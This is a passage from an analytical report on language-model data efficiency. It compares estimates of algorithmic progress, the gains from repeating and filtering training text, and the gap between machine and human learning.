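The Slowrun's multiplier is also high because its baseline is weak. One ordinary pass with the network from *q0* already matches nanochat trained on 2.3 times as much text, and four ordinary passes match it trained on 4.0 times as much (own arithmetic). Dividing 12.9 by 4.0 gives 3.2, a rough estimate of what hundreds of further passes and copies added beyond modest repetition. This is close to the multiplier of 3.75 for the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues built. Both experiments suggest that, for a developer who already repeats text a few times, the known ways of using extra computation have about the same effect as three or four times as much text. That is less than two doublings of data efficiency, while even the low estimate of the gap is ten doublings.

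### Do the savings survive at larger scales?

Kim and colleagues repeated their measurements with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the ceiling on the gain in data efficiency was at least fivefold at every dataset size. The figure for the largest dataset is extrapolated, because it compares the ensembles with a standard recipe trained on about 8 billion tokens, five times as many as the team ever gave it. Their expectation that the gains will persist with still more text also rests on an extrapolated curve. Q Labs calls the behaviour of its methods at larger scales an open question.

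Qwen3's training set, at 36 trillion tokens, is 22,500 times larger than the largest that Kim and colleagues used. Muennighoff and colleagues tested simple repetition at a much larger scale than Kim and colleagues, training on up to 900 billion tokens in total, but the evidence supports only a few passes over the data at that scale.

Even if the data savings persist, achieving them may take too much computation to be practical. Each network in the five-network ensemble had seven parameters per training token. Kimi K2 used about 15 trillion tokens. At the same ratio, an ensemble trained on that much text would need five networks of 105 trillion parameters, each with roughly as many parameters as Patel estimates the brain has synapses. If each network made sixteen passes through the text, training would take about 11,000 times as much computation as a compute-optimal run on the same text (own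 arithmetic). Kim and colleagues cite fourfold yearly growth in training computation, and at that rate an increase of this size would take almost seven years. Nobody has tested how much of the data saving would remain with smaller networks or fewer passes at that scale.

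## How fast have better algorithms cut the data needed?

Larger networks and extra computation reduce the data needed, but these reductions level off well before machines match human data efficiency. Closing the rest of the gap depends on how quickly researchers find better learning algorithms. In reinforcement learning, researchers have directly measured how far the data requirement has fallen. For language models, most estimates are of the fall in computation instead, and converting them into reductions in data requires further assumptions.

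### Doubling times in reinforcement learning

In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) used training curves from published papers to find how many samples each method needed to reach a fixed score. A sample is one step of experience, such as a frame of a game. A method that needs half the samples counts as twice as efficient. For each paper's publication date, he recorded the best efficiency achieved by then, and fitted an exponential curve to these values. He included the dates of papers that set no record, so periods of stagnation slow the measured trend.

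The next table gives his results for three families of tasks. The yearly gains are own arithmetic from his doubling times.

| Tasks | Years | Doubling time of sample efficiency | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, played from screen images | 2015–2019 | 10 to 18 months | 1.6 to 2.3 times |
| Simulated movement, such as walking, with exact positions supplied | 2015–2020 | 5 to 24 months | 1.4 to 5.7 times |
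| Simulated movement, from images only | 2018–2020 | 4 to 9 months | 2.5 to 9.5 times |

Much of the spread within each family comes from the choice of target score. On Atari, the doubling time was 11 months for the score of DQN, a system from 2015, and 18 months for the score of C51, a stronger one from 2017. For a simulated running cheetah controlled from images, it rose from 3.7 months at a score of 400 to 9.2 months at 800. But for a simulated one-legged hopper, it fell from 24 months at a score of 1,000 to 8 months at 3,000.

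Some of the estimates also depend heavily on how Dorner fitted the curve. For example, the record for reaching C51's score changed only once in three years. Counting only the dates of new records shortens the estimated doubling time from 18 months to 1.2 months, while extending the series to August 2020, with no further improvement, lengthens it to 43 months. For most estimates, the choice of method mattered much less. The very fast rates for movement from images are less reliable than the others because they cover only about two years.

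Part of the progress came from tuning existing methods. Researchers made Rainbow, an Atari method from 2017, more than ten times as data-efficient on a subset of the games by updating its network more often for each new frame. This replaces data with computation, as repeated passes over the same text do. Dorner thinks such tuning has diminishing returns and often doesn't transfer to new problems.

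The exponential trend cannot continue for long on tasks that already need few samples. If it did, within six and a half years a simulated walker would need only one sample to reach a score of 400. Progress had already stalled on the full set of Atari games, where Dorner found that, as of summer 2020, nothing had improved on the 2018 record for sample efficiency.

These rates probably overstate what to expect for language, because language models are pretrained on a fixed dataset of text. A game-playing agent collects its own data by choosing its actions, and some of the gains came from better exploration. Dorner expects slower progress when an agent has to learn from a fixed dataset, because better exploration cannot help there.

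### Effective data in language models

The same approach works less well for language models, because researchers have rarely published how much text a model needed to reach each level of performance. In image recognition, which has a similar problem, estimates based on a single threshold can vary about tenfold depending on how difficult the threshold is, according to Erdil's *Algorithmic progress*. The alternative is to fit a scaling law that includes the date, which in effect averages over many thresholds. Ho (2024) points out in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* that fitting such a law needs a lot of data and assumes a form for the law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

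Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took this approach. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with their sizes, training sets and losses on three standard collections of text, and used at most three models from each paper. They then fitted a version of the law by Hoffmann and colleagues in which parameters and data both become more useful every year:

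$$L = \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{a}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{b}}$$

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the growth rates. D e^(g_D t) is the effective data, the amount of text that a model from the reference date would have needed to do as well. If g_D is 0.69, the text needed to keep the data term the same halves each year. The formula leaves out the floor, E, because the published results were too noisy to estimate it, and adding it back barely changed the overall rate.

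Training computation is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the growth rate of effective computation is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data, g_N + g_D. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain per year (interval 1.8 to 6.3; own arithmetic).

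Ho and colleagues could not reliably split this gain between parameters and data. Their central estimates put nearly all of it in the data term, which implies that the text needed fell by a factor of 2.5 a year while the parameters needed fell by only 6% (own arithmetic). But the 95% interval for progress in the data term includes zero. When they refitted the law to random resamples of the models, higher estimates of progress in the data term came with lower estimates for parameters, and sometimes one of the two rates was negative. Only the sum of the two rates was stable enough to be statistically significant.

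Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found the opposite pattern in image recognition. Using a similar statistical model, it attributed more than 75% of algorithmic progress to better use of computation and only a minority to better use of data. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tasks and formulas differ, but the discrepancy makes it risky to rely on the factor of 2.5.

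The fit also cannot distinguish better algorithms from better training text. A model trained on well-chosen text would appear to have a more efficient algorithm, so the measured rate includes improvements in both.

### Are all laboratories equally advanced?

The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that they choose how much data and computation to use after seeing how well their methods work.

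If the laboratory with the best methods stops at a modest amount of text because that is enough to produce the leading model, while a rival with worse methods trains on far more, the extra text will appear to bring little benefit in a fit based only on the date and the amount of text. The fit will therefore underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement over the years to algorithmic progress. The bias reverses if the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text.

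Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The fitted rate was 93% a year when the correlation between the quality of a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was 0.5. He warns that the exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

Some evidence suggests that the bias is towards overstating progress. In controlled experiments, which keep the method fixed, the data exponent b is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by b, so as a first pass, Whitfill concludes that the estimated growth rate is about nine times too high. Correcting for this would reduce the central estimate for data from 2.5 times a year to 1.1 (own arithmetic). He adds that the exponents could differ for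 many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the range of model sizes in their sample. A co-author of the original study nevertheless accepts, in Epoch AI's essay on software progress, that the objection may be devastating.

### What do experiments find?

Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can change the method and keep everything else the same. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. Most changes, such as a newer way of encoding word order or a different learning-rate schedule, had compute multipliers below two. If the separate gains multiplied, all the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, would have given a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM. The measured improvement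 was only 7.9-fold.

They then trained a range of sizes to see whether the gains grow with scale. The modern transformer kept a nearly constant advantage over a transformer with its newer components removed. Its advantage over the LSTM kept growing, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the growth to the much larger training runs of 2023. Over 2012 to 2023 they could account for a total compute multiplier of 3,360, or about 2.1 a year:

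| Change | Compute multiplier at the scale of 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better split of computation between model size and data | 3.7 |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Both come from changes developers had made by 2022, and the gains grew afterwards because training runs got larger. At 10^16 operations, a tiny run by current standards, the total gain over the period could be as low as 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year (own arithmetic).

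The yearly rate therefore depends on the starting method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, which is a growth rate of zero. A projection that starts from today's models needs the rate relative to those models, because developers who already use transformers can't gain again by switching to them.

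These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The transformers had at most 29 million parameters, and the largest runs used about 10^18 operations, compared with about 10^22 for the notable models of 2023. A small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change the figure of 352 substantially, and better settings for the LSTM might narrow its disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues also did not experiment with the choice of training text.

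### The speedrun

In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) used a public contest to estimate a rate without such a long extrapolation. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token, and all entrants use the same text collection and eight processors of the same type.

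Gundlach had AI models estimate the computation behind each record from the contest's logs. Nearly all the time savings came from doing fewer operations, and better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1. The entrants cut the computation needed roughly 30-fold. Gundlach treats the starting recipe as representative of GPT-2, from 2019, and spreads the gain over the seven years to 2026, which gives an improvement of 1.6 times a year.

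The yearly rate depends greatly on the period chosen. The contest only began in 2024, and spread over two years, the same gain comes to about 5.5 a year (own arithmetic). The longer period is the better guide if entrants spent much of their time combining improvements that other researchers had found since 2019. The shorter one would suggest that a concentrated effort can make much faster progress, at least on a small model.

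The speedrun's rate of 1.6 times a year is close to the 1.58 that Gundlach interpolates from the earlier experiments at about 10^18 operations. But from 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments account for a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun's rate implies 6.77. Gundlach suspects that some of the speedrun's improvements don't work on larger models or are too specific to the speedrun, but also that the experiments missed some real innovations. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the speedrun's methods saved nearly as much as they did at 124 million.

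Adding his rough estimate of the gains from better training text and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2 a year.

### A lower estimate

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, total less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of two or three to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 to five well-studied changes combined, and perhaps another factor of two to tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out. He says that he is far from an expert and that the figures are guesses. His earlier total was a factor of three to five, which he raised after readers objected.

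Byrnes thinks the faster estimates count other things. He attributes the 8-month halving time mostly to the transformer's advantage, which grows as developers train larger models. Amodei's guess of about fourfold progress a year would compound to a factor of 16,000 over seven years (own arithmetic), and Byrnes suspects that it includes work on hardware. For example, when a company buys more chips, the connections between them may slow training down, and engineers then restore the original speed. If the engineers' fix is counted as algorithmic progress and the chips as extra computation, the same gain is counted twice.

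As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, which came seven years after GPT-2 and matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests at about a 600th of the cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better engineering for 2.5 and better training text for 8. This leaves a factor of 5 for the learning algorithm, or a factor of about 1.3 a year. Many other splits would also multiply to 600, so this one shows that his estimate is possible but doesn't confirm it.

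Byrnes's estimate also excludes methods that let models handle longer passages of text, which he considers very important but cannot quantify.

### From compute gains to data gains

To convert these compute multipliers into data multipliers, start from compute-optimal training, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Then N = D/20, and the computation is

$$C = 6ND = 0.3\,D^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{C}{0.3}}$$

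The best amount of training text grows with the square root of computation. If a better method reaches the same loss with m times less computation, and its best ratio is still 20 tokens per parameter, it needs √m times less text. Methods that cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year would therefore cut the text needed by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

The fitted exponents in the scaling law give nearly the same result. The optimal amount of text grows as compute to the power a/(a + b), which is 0.49 in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues and 0.55 with the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues. The threefold compute gain is then equivalent to a 1.7-fold or 1.8-fold data gain (own arithmetic).

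The square-root rule assumes that a new method reduces the need for parameters and the need for data by the same factor (g_N = g_D in the formula used by Ho and colleagues). But the two reductions can differ. A threefold compute gain could come entirely from needing fewer parameters, with no saving in data, or entirely from needing a third as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues found a better split between model size and data, which improved compute efficiency by a factor of 3.7 in the results of Gundlach and colleagues but increased the need for text. By the refitted law, a compute-optimal network would match GPT-3's loss with 1.6 times less computation but would need about 780 billion tokens, 2.6 times as many as GPT-3 used (own arithmetic), so the compute multiplier is 1.6 and the data multiplier is about 0.4.

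The rule also fails for engineering gains such as faster code or cheaper arithmetic, which lower the cost of processing each token but not the number of tokens the network needs. It doesn't describe overtrained models either, because their developers may use a better method to make the model even smaller rather than train it on less text.

For the speedrun, the square root probably understates the saving in data. The model's size is nearly fixed, so if the computation per token also stays about the same, entrants can save operations only by training on fewer tokens. The data multiplier would then be close to 1.6 a year instead of 1.3.

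The last column of the next table is this report's own calculation, which applies the square-root rule to every estimate of computation. The other rows measure samples or text directly.

| Estimate | What it measures | Years | Yearly gain | Data quality held fixed? | Yearly data gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorner, Atari | Samples for a given score | 2015–2019 | 1.6 to 2.3 | Yes, same games | 1.6 to 2.3 |
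| Dorner, simulated movement | Samples for a given score | 2015–2020 | 1.4 to 9.5 | Yes, same tasks | 1.4 to 9.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, computation | Computation for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | No | 1.6 (1.3 to 2.5) |
| Ho and colleagues, data | Text for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 2.5, not statistically significant | No | 2.5 |
| The same, with Whitfill's first-pass correction | Text for a given loss | 2012–2023 | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |
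| Gundlach and colleagues | Computation relative to an LSTM, at growing scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Yes, total excludes better text | 1.4 |
| Gundlach, speedrun | Computation for a fixed loss and model size | 2019–2026 | 1.6 | Yes | 1.3, or up to 1.6 |
| Byrnes | Computation, core algorithm after the transformer | 2018–2026 | 1.3 | Yes, counted separately | 1.1 |
| Epoch AI's essay, best guess | Computation for a given capability, including later training stages | Recent | 10 (2 to 50) | No | Rule doesn't apply |

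The speedrun and Byrnes's estimate are the most relevant to a projection that starts from today's transformers and excludes gains from better text. They imply that the data requirement falls by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6 a year, so data efficiency doubles every eighteen months to seven years (own arithmetic). The 1.6 figure is based on one small model, and the 1.1 figure is one person's guess.

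## How much of the measured progress comes from better data?

A new model may reach last year's score on fewer tokens because its training method extracts more from each token, or because developers chose text with more useful information per token. Only a better training method makes the model a better learner, and the time until machine learning matches human data efficiency depends on how fast these methods improve. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that training has become much more efficient in recent years and suspects that developers have mostly broadened and improved the data.

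Let D(r, x) be the number of tokens that training recipe r needs to reach some score when it learns from text collection x. The total saving between an old model and a new one then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{D(\text{old},\text{old})}{D(\text{new},\text{new})} = \frac{D(\text{old},\text{old})}{D(\text{new},\text{old})} \times \frac{D(\text{new},\text{old})}{D(\text{new},\text{new})}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much the learner improved, because it changes the recipe and keeps the old text. The second keeps the new recipe and changes the text, so it measures how much the text improved. As an invented example, suppose the old model needed 100 billion tokens and the new one needs 10 billion. If the new recipe needs 50 billion tokens of the old text, the learner has improved by a factor of two and the text by a factor of five. We can only see the combined factor of ten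 from published models, because nobody releases a new model trained on old text.

### How filtering works

FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, is a well-documented example. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) started with 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. They removed adult sites, repetitive pages and non-English pages, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Deleting near-duplicates within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion. Simple rules, such as dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation, reduced it further to the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb.

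A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It was instructed to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. A small classifier, trained to imitate these ratings, then scored all of FineWeb. Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the collection. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

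Penedo and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or its filtered subset, FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a test of school science. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens. Matrix, a rival web collection, took about 300 billion tokens to reach similar accuracy, or 7.9 times as many. FineWeb was still at about 33% after 350 billion tokens, which implies that filtering reduced the text needed by a factor of roughly nine or more (own arithmetic). But guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so these multipliers compare models that scored only about eight or nine percentage points above chance.

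Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a contest, *DataComp-LM*, in which everyone uses the same training recipe and only the text differs. To build their own best collection, DCLM-Baseline, they filtered web pages with a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. They trained it to tell random web pages from two kinds of good example: instructions with model answers, and popular explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. They kept the top 10% of pages.

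The choice of good examples mattered a lot. With the instructions and Reddit explanations, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 on a set of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With Wikipedia as the good example, the same procedure gave 35.7. Filtered web collections also differ from each other. After 280 billion training tokens, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, and one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. The recipe was identical, so the difference comes from the text alone. Llama 2, of similar size, scored 45.8% after 2 trillion tokens, about seven times as many, but its recipe also differed.

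### Training old recipes on new text

In a September 2026 article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Han reported an experiment that varied both the model recipe and the training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered web crawl.

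They trained models at five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens (own arithmetic). Losses on different collections are not comparable, so they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. To calculate a compute multiplier, they found the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or collection matched a reference model's score.

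| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier at 10^19 operations | Yearly gain (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | About 15 (own arithmetic from the yearly gain) | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The multiplier from better text was therefore 3.2 times as large as the one from better recipes. Under the square-root rule for compute-optimal training, the recipe gain of 1.24 a year cuts the text needed by a factor of about 1.11 a year (own arithmetic). This factor is at the bottom of the range of 1.1 to 1.6 from the speedrun and Byrnes's estimate, and it implies that data efficiency doubles about every six and a half years.

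Patel and Han also trained every recipe on every collection at 3.16 × 10^18 operations, for a total of 49 models. A formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe and a fixed number for each collection explained 88% of the variation in scores. They conclude that improvements from recipes and from collections are mostly independent.

But the compute multipliers don't look independent. Independent gains of 12.0 from the text and 3.7 from the recipe would multiply to 44, but the joint gain is only about 15. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, moving to the 2025 recipe adds a factor of only about 1.25 for someone who already has the 2025 text (own arithmetic), though the standard deviations are wide enough to allow a factor of 1.7 or no gain at all. One possible reason is that scores rise faster with compute on good text, so the same number of extra points corresponds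 to a smaller compute saving. The figure of 1.24 a year may therefore be too high an estimate of how fast learners improve when the text is already good.

Patel and Han list many reasons for caution. They trained only one model for each cell of the grid and tuned mainly the peak learning rate. GPT-NeoX's recipe did better than GPT-2's at the smaller budgets but worse at the largest. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, code and medical papers, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions. Choosing a different recipe or collection for a given year, or testing the models on coding, could change the multipliers considerably.

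Scale is a more serious limitation. Several of the newer recipe changes keep training stable in very large networks, which doesn't help small ones, and others make models cheaper to run. Patel and Han think the main achievement of recipe research was making much larger training runs possible. They also suspect that a large network has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text, while a small one has little to spare.

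Evidence from larger runs partly supports them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compared over 500 models and found that the best share of text to keep rises with the training budget, from 3% at 10^20 operations to 30% at 10^23. Filtering still helped at every budget tested, up to 10^22. Training the largest model in *DataComp-LM* took about 10^23 operations, 10,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget. That model scored within 3 points of Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model on MMLU with 6.6 times less computation. The gains from better text therefore don't disappear in larger models, but a developer who needs tens of trillions of tokens cannot filter as strictly as one who needs six billion.

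### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

The experiment resembles one that Beren Millidge proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He suggested training models with 2022 and 2025 recipes, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, to see where the gains come from. He expected the data to account for the overwhelming majority of them. His main example is Qwen3, whose design and training method he calls practically identical to those of Llama 2. He argues that even with an endless supply of Llama 2's training text, a developer would need vastly more computation to match Qwen3.

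Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. He says developers replaced nearly random web pages with text aimed at the skills they test, including large amounts of machine-written mathematics and code. Llama 2 probably knows more than newer models about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data and each took in around $1 billion. He offers all this as his judgement from working in the field, without detailed measurements. The spending shows that developers value better data, but it is weak evidence of how much computation or text that data saves.

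In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, the author accepts that better data probably accounts for most of the gains, but isn't convinced that this explanation fits the measurements. Some studies that tried to exclude machine-written data and distilled models still found very fast progress.

In experiments for their paper, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains up to 2023 to changes in algorithms, but the results don't settle how much better data contributed. In an online discussion of Millidge's essay, one reader calculated that the experiments leave only a factor of three unexplained, but noted that the estimates measure loss on pretraining text and that better data may improve test scores much more. One of the paper's co-authors replied that the paper doesn't attribute the remaining factor to data, and that its loss-based measure misses many innovations that improve performance.

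Gundlach himself argues that much of the apparent gain comes from how developers used their data. He starts from reproductions of GPT-2 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. GPT-2's largest version apparently trained on 100 billion tokens by making about ten passes over a small collection of text. Karpathy matched its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short description, with under 30 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, an apparent saving of three to four times. For the smallest version, he needed under 10 billion, an apparent saving of ten times. But Karpathy also used fresh text and a better ratio of tokens to parameters, so part of the saving didn't come from better text. Gundlach suspects that quality alone, with the amount of data held fixed, accounts for a factor of 2 to 4.

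Repetition explains less of the difference than he suggests. By the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, ten passes over a collection are as useful as 7.8 passes' worth of fresh text, so repetition wasted only about a fifth of GPT-2's tokens (own arithmetic). Repetition probably had little effect in Patel and Han's experiment either, because a compute-optimal run at their largest budget needs fewer tokens than OpenWebText contains. Their 12-fold gain nonetheless agrees with Gundlach's range better than it first appears, because it is a saving in computation, which by the square-root rule corresponds to about 3.5 times less text.

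### When the text resembles the test

A filter can raise scores by selecting text that looks like the test questions. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) examined this in models of 350 million parameters, using filters built from six sets of good examples. As they made each filter stricter, accuracy on the easier part of ARC generally rose. But the models' predictions of the good examples themselves usually improved at first and then got worse. With two of the example sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted those examples worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

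The reason lies in what the classifier scores. If p_good(x) is the probability of a page x among the good examples and p_web(x) its probability on the ordinary web, an ideal classifier gives the page a score of

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

A page scores highly if pages like it are much more common among the good examples than on the web. A strict filter therefore selects for the features that most distinguish the good examples from the web and gives little weight to their other features. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of good examples into tenths by score, the highest-scoring tenths were also the most similar to ARC.

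They then tested whether the classifiers detect quality in a stronger sense. If some text is cleaner, a model trained on it should sometimes predict messy text better than a model trained on messy text does, because clean text is easier to learn from. Text that they had corrupted to varying degrees showed this pattern, but text sorted by the classifiers did not. They conclude that the classifiers measure something closer to similarity of style or subject. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) raises the same doubt about filters like FineWeb-Edu's. The FineWeb-Edu model predicts Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code better than the FineWeb model, but it predicts Reddit, Twitter and general web pages worse.

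*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* deliberately selected training data that resembled ten standard tests, by ranking web pages on their similarity to the tests' practice questions and keeping the top pages. This gave a compute multiplier of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over lightly filtered text, but the models did worse on other tasks. When selection targeted 39 different tests instead, the models still matched or beat DCLM-Baseline on the original ten. Some of the benefit of filtering is therefore general, and some comes from matching a particular set of tests.

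The next table gives the estimates in the same unit. The last column converts savings in computation using the square-root rule. The multiplier of 2.2 is 4.7 divided by 2.1 (own arithmetic).

| Better text | Compared with | Tests | Saving reported | Times less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Matrix | MMLU | 7.9 times fewer tokens | 7.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline | Lightly filtered web pages | Ten standard tests | 2.2 times less computation | 1.5 |
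| Pages similar to the tests | Lightly filtered web pages | The same ten | 4.7 times less computation | 2.2 |
| UltraFineWeb | OpenWebText | Ten fairly easy tests | 12.0 times less computation | 3.5 |
| Gundlach's estimate | Older text, same amount | Mainly HellaSwag | 2 to 4 times | 2 to 4 |

The 7.9-fold saving comes from filtering text for school knowledge and then testing academic knowledge. On broader sets of tests, better text gives a saving of about 1.5 to 3.5 times. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) treats multipliers of 6 to 9 as typical and uses them to recommend how to divide a development budget, though it warns that figures from different studies may not be comparable.

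Leakage, in which test questions get into the training text, is a different problem from resemblance. Li and colleagues removed passages that matched MMLU and HellaSwag questions from DCLM-Baseline and retrained the model. Its scores rose slightly, so leaked questions don't explain its advantage. The same may not hold for newer models, because *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that test sets have entered the pretraining data of recent base models. A leaked test would make a model look more data-efficient even if neither its training method nor the rest of its training text had improved.

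### Counting the discarded text

A model's training token count leaves out the text that developers searched to select those tokens. FineWeb-Edu keeps one in every 11.5 tokens of FineWeb. A model trained on 38 billion FineWeb-Edu tokens reached 33.6% on MMLU, but selecting those tokens meant searching about 440 billion tokens of FineWeb (own arithmetic). That is more than the 300 billion tokens that a model trained on Matrix, without that filter, needed to reach the same score. *DataComp-LM* lets contestants search about 57 raw tokens for every token they train on, at all five model sizes.

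Discarded text doesn't belong in a measure of how well a model learns, because the model never learned from it, but it does matter for how long the supply of text will last. If filtering keeps a share k of a collection and makes each remaining token worth m ordinary ones, the filtered collection is worth k × m times the original. With k at 0.087 and m at about nine, FineWeb-Edu is worth about 0.8 times as much as the whole of FineWeb (own arithmetic), even on the kind of test that suits it best. Filtering saved computation but didn't increase the effective supply of data. A developer can repeat the filtered text a few times, but can also repeat the unfiltered text.

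FineWeb-Edu's filter is a classifier trained on ratings from a Llama 3 model, which was itself trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on 38 billion filtered tokens therefore benefits indirectly from the larger dataset, much as a pupil benefits from what a textbook's author has read.

### Is a child's input curated too?

Some of the human advantage in data efficiency may also come from better data. Adults simplify their speech to children, and schools present subjects in a planned order with explanations and exercises. FineWeb-Edu's filter selects training data in a similar way, with instructions to favor grade-school and middle-school material. Millidge compares a well-trained model to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth, but this analogy is not evidence about what children hear.

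Other evidence suggests that curation explains little of children's advantage over models. Children learn to talk even in cultures where adults address little speech to them. In the BabyLM challenge, models trained on partly child-friendly text still fell short of people on understanding, and presenting easier text first didn't consistently help. Models also did worse when trained on babies' head-camera footage than on curated data, so a child's visual experience doesn't seem to be unusually good training material for current models.

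Even a generous allowance for curation would leave a large gap. Filtering saved at most a factor of nine on any test above, and dividing the middle estimate of 30,000 by nine leaves about 3,300 (own arithmetic). The true allowance should be smaller, because recent models' training text is already heavily curated. According to Millidge, Qwen3's training text matches its tests far more closely than any child's upbringing does, yet it still came to 36 trillion tokens.

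### What would a clean test hold fixed?

To measure improvements in the learner alone, researchers would train each year's recipe on the same text, with the same number of passes, and count the tokens needed to reach a given score. They would have to tune each recipe equally well and repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because some recipe changes help only in large networks. To measure improvements in the text alone, they would keep the recipe and the original pool of text fixed, vary how they select from the pool, and report how many tokens they searched and how many they kept.

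Existing experiments each meet some of these conditions. *DataComp-LM* fixes the recipe and the pool. The NanoGPT speedrun and the Slowrun fix the text, so better curation cannot explain progress between their records, but they use small models and measure loss rather than abilities. Patel and Han's grid varies recipe and text separately and measures abilities, but its budgets are small and set in units of computation. Repeating it with budgets fixed in tokens would remove the need for the square-root rule.

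The tests would also need to be independent of the filters. Researchers have spent years adjusting their filters to raise scores on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, so even a filter that never sees the questions may favour text that resembles them. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a more direct version, in which developers train a model on candidate texts and then show the classifier the ones that improved the model most as examples of good text. New tests, written after the filtering was finished and on subjects the filter's designers had not considered, would show how much of the saving is general. For a comparison with people, the model would also have to learn from text that a person could plausibly have heard or read, since a better selection of web pages cannot make it a better learner.

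## Should synthetic, rephrased and distilled text count as training data?

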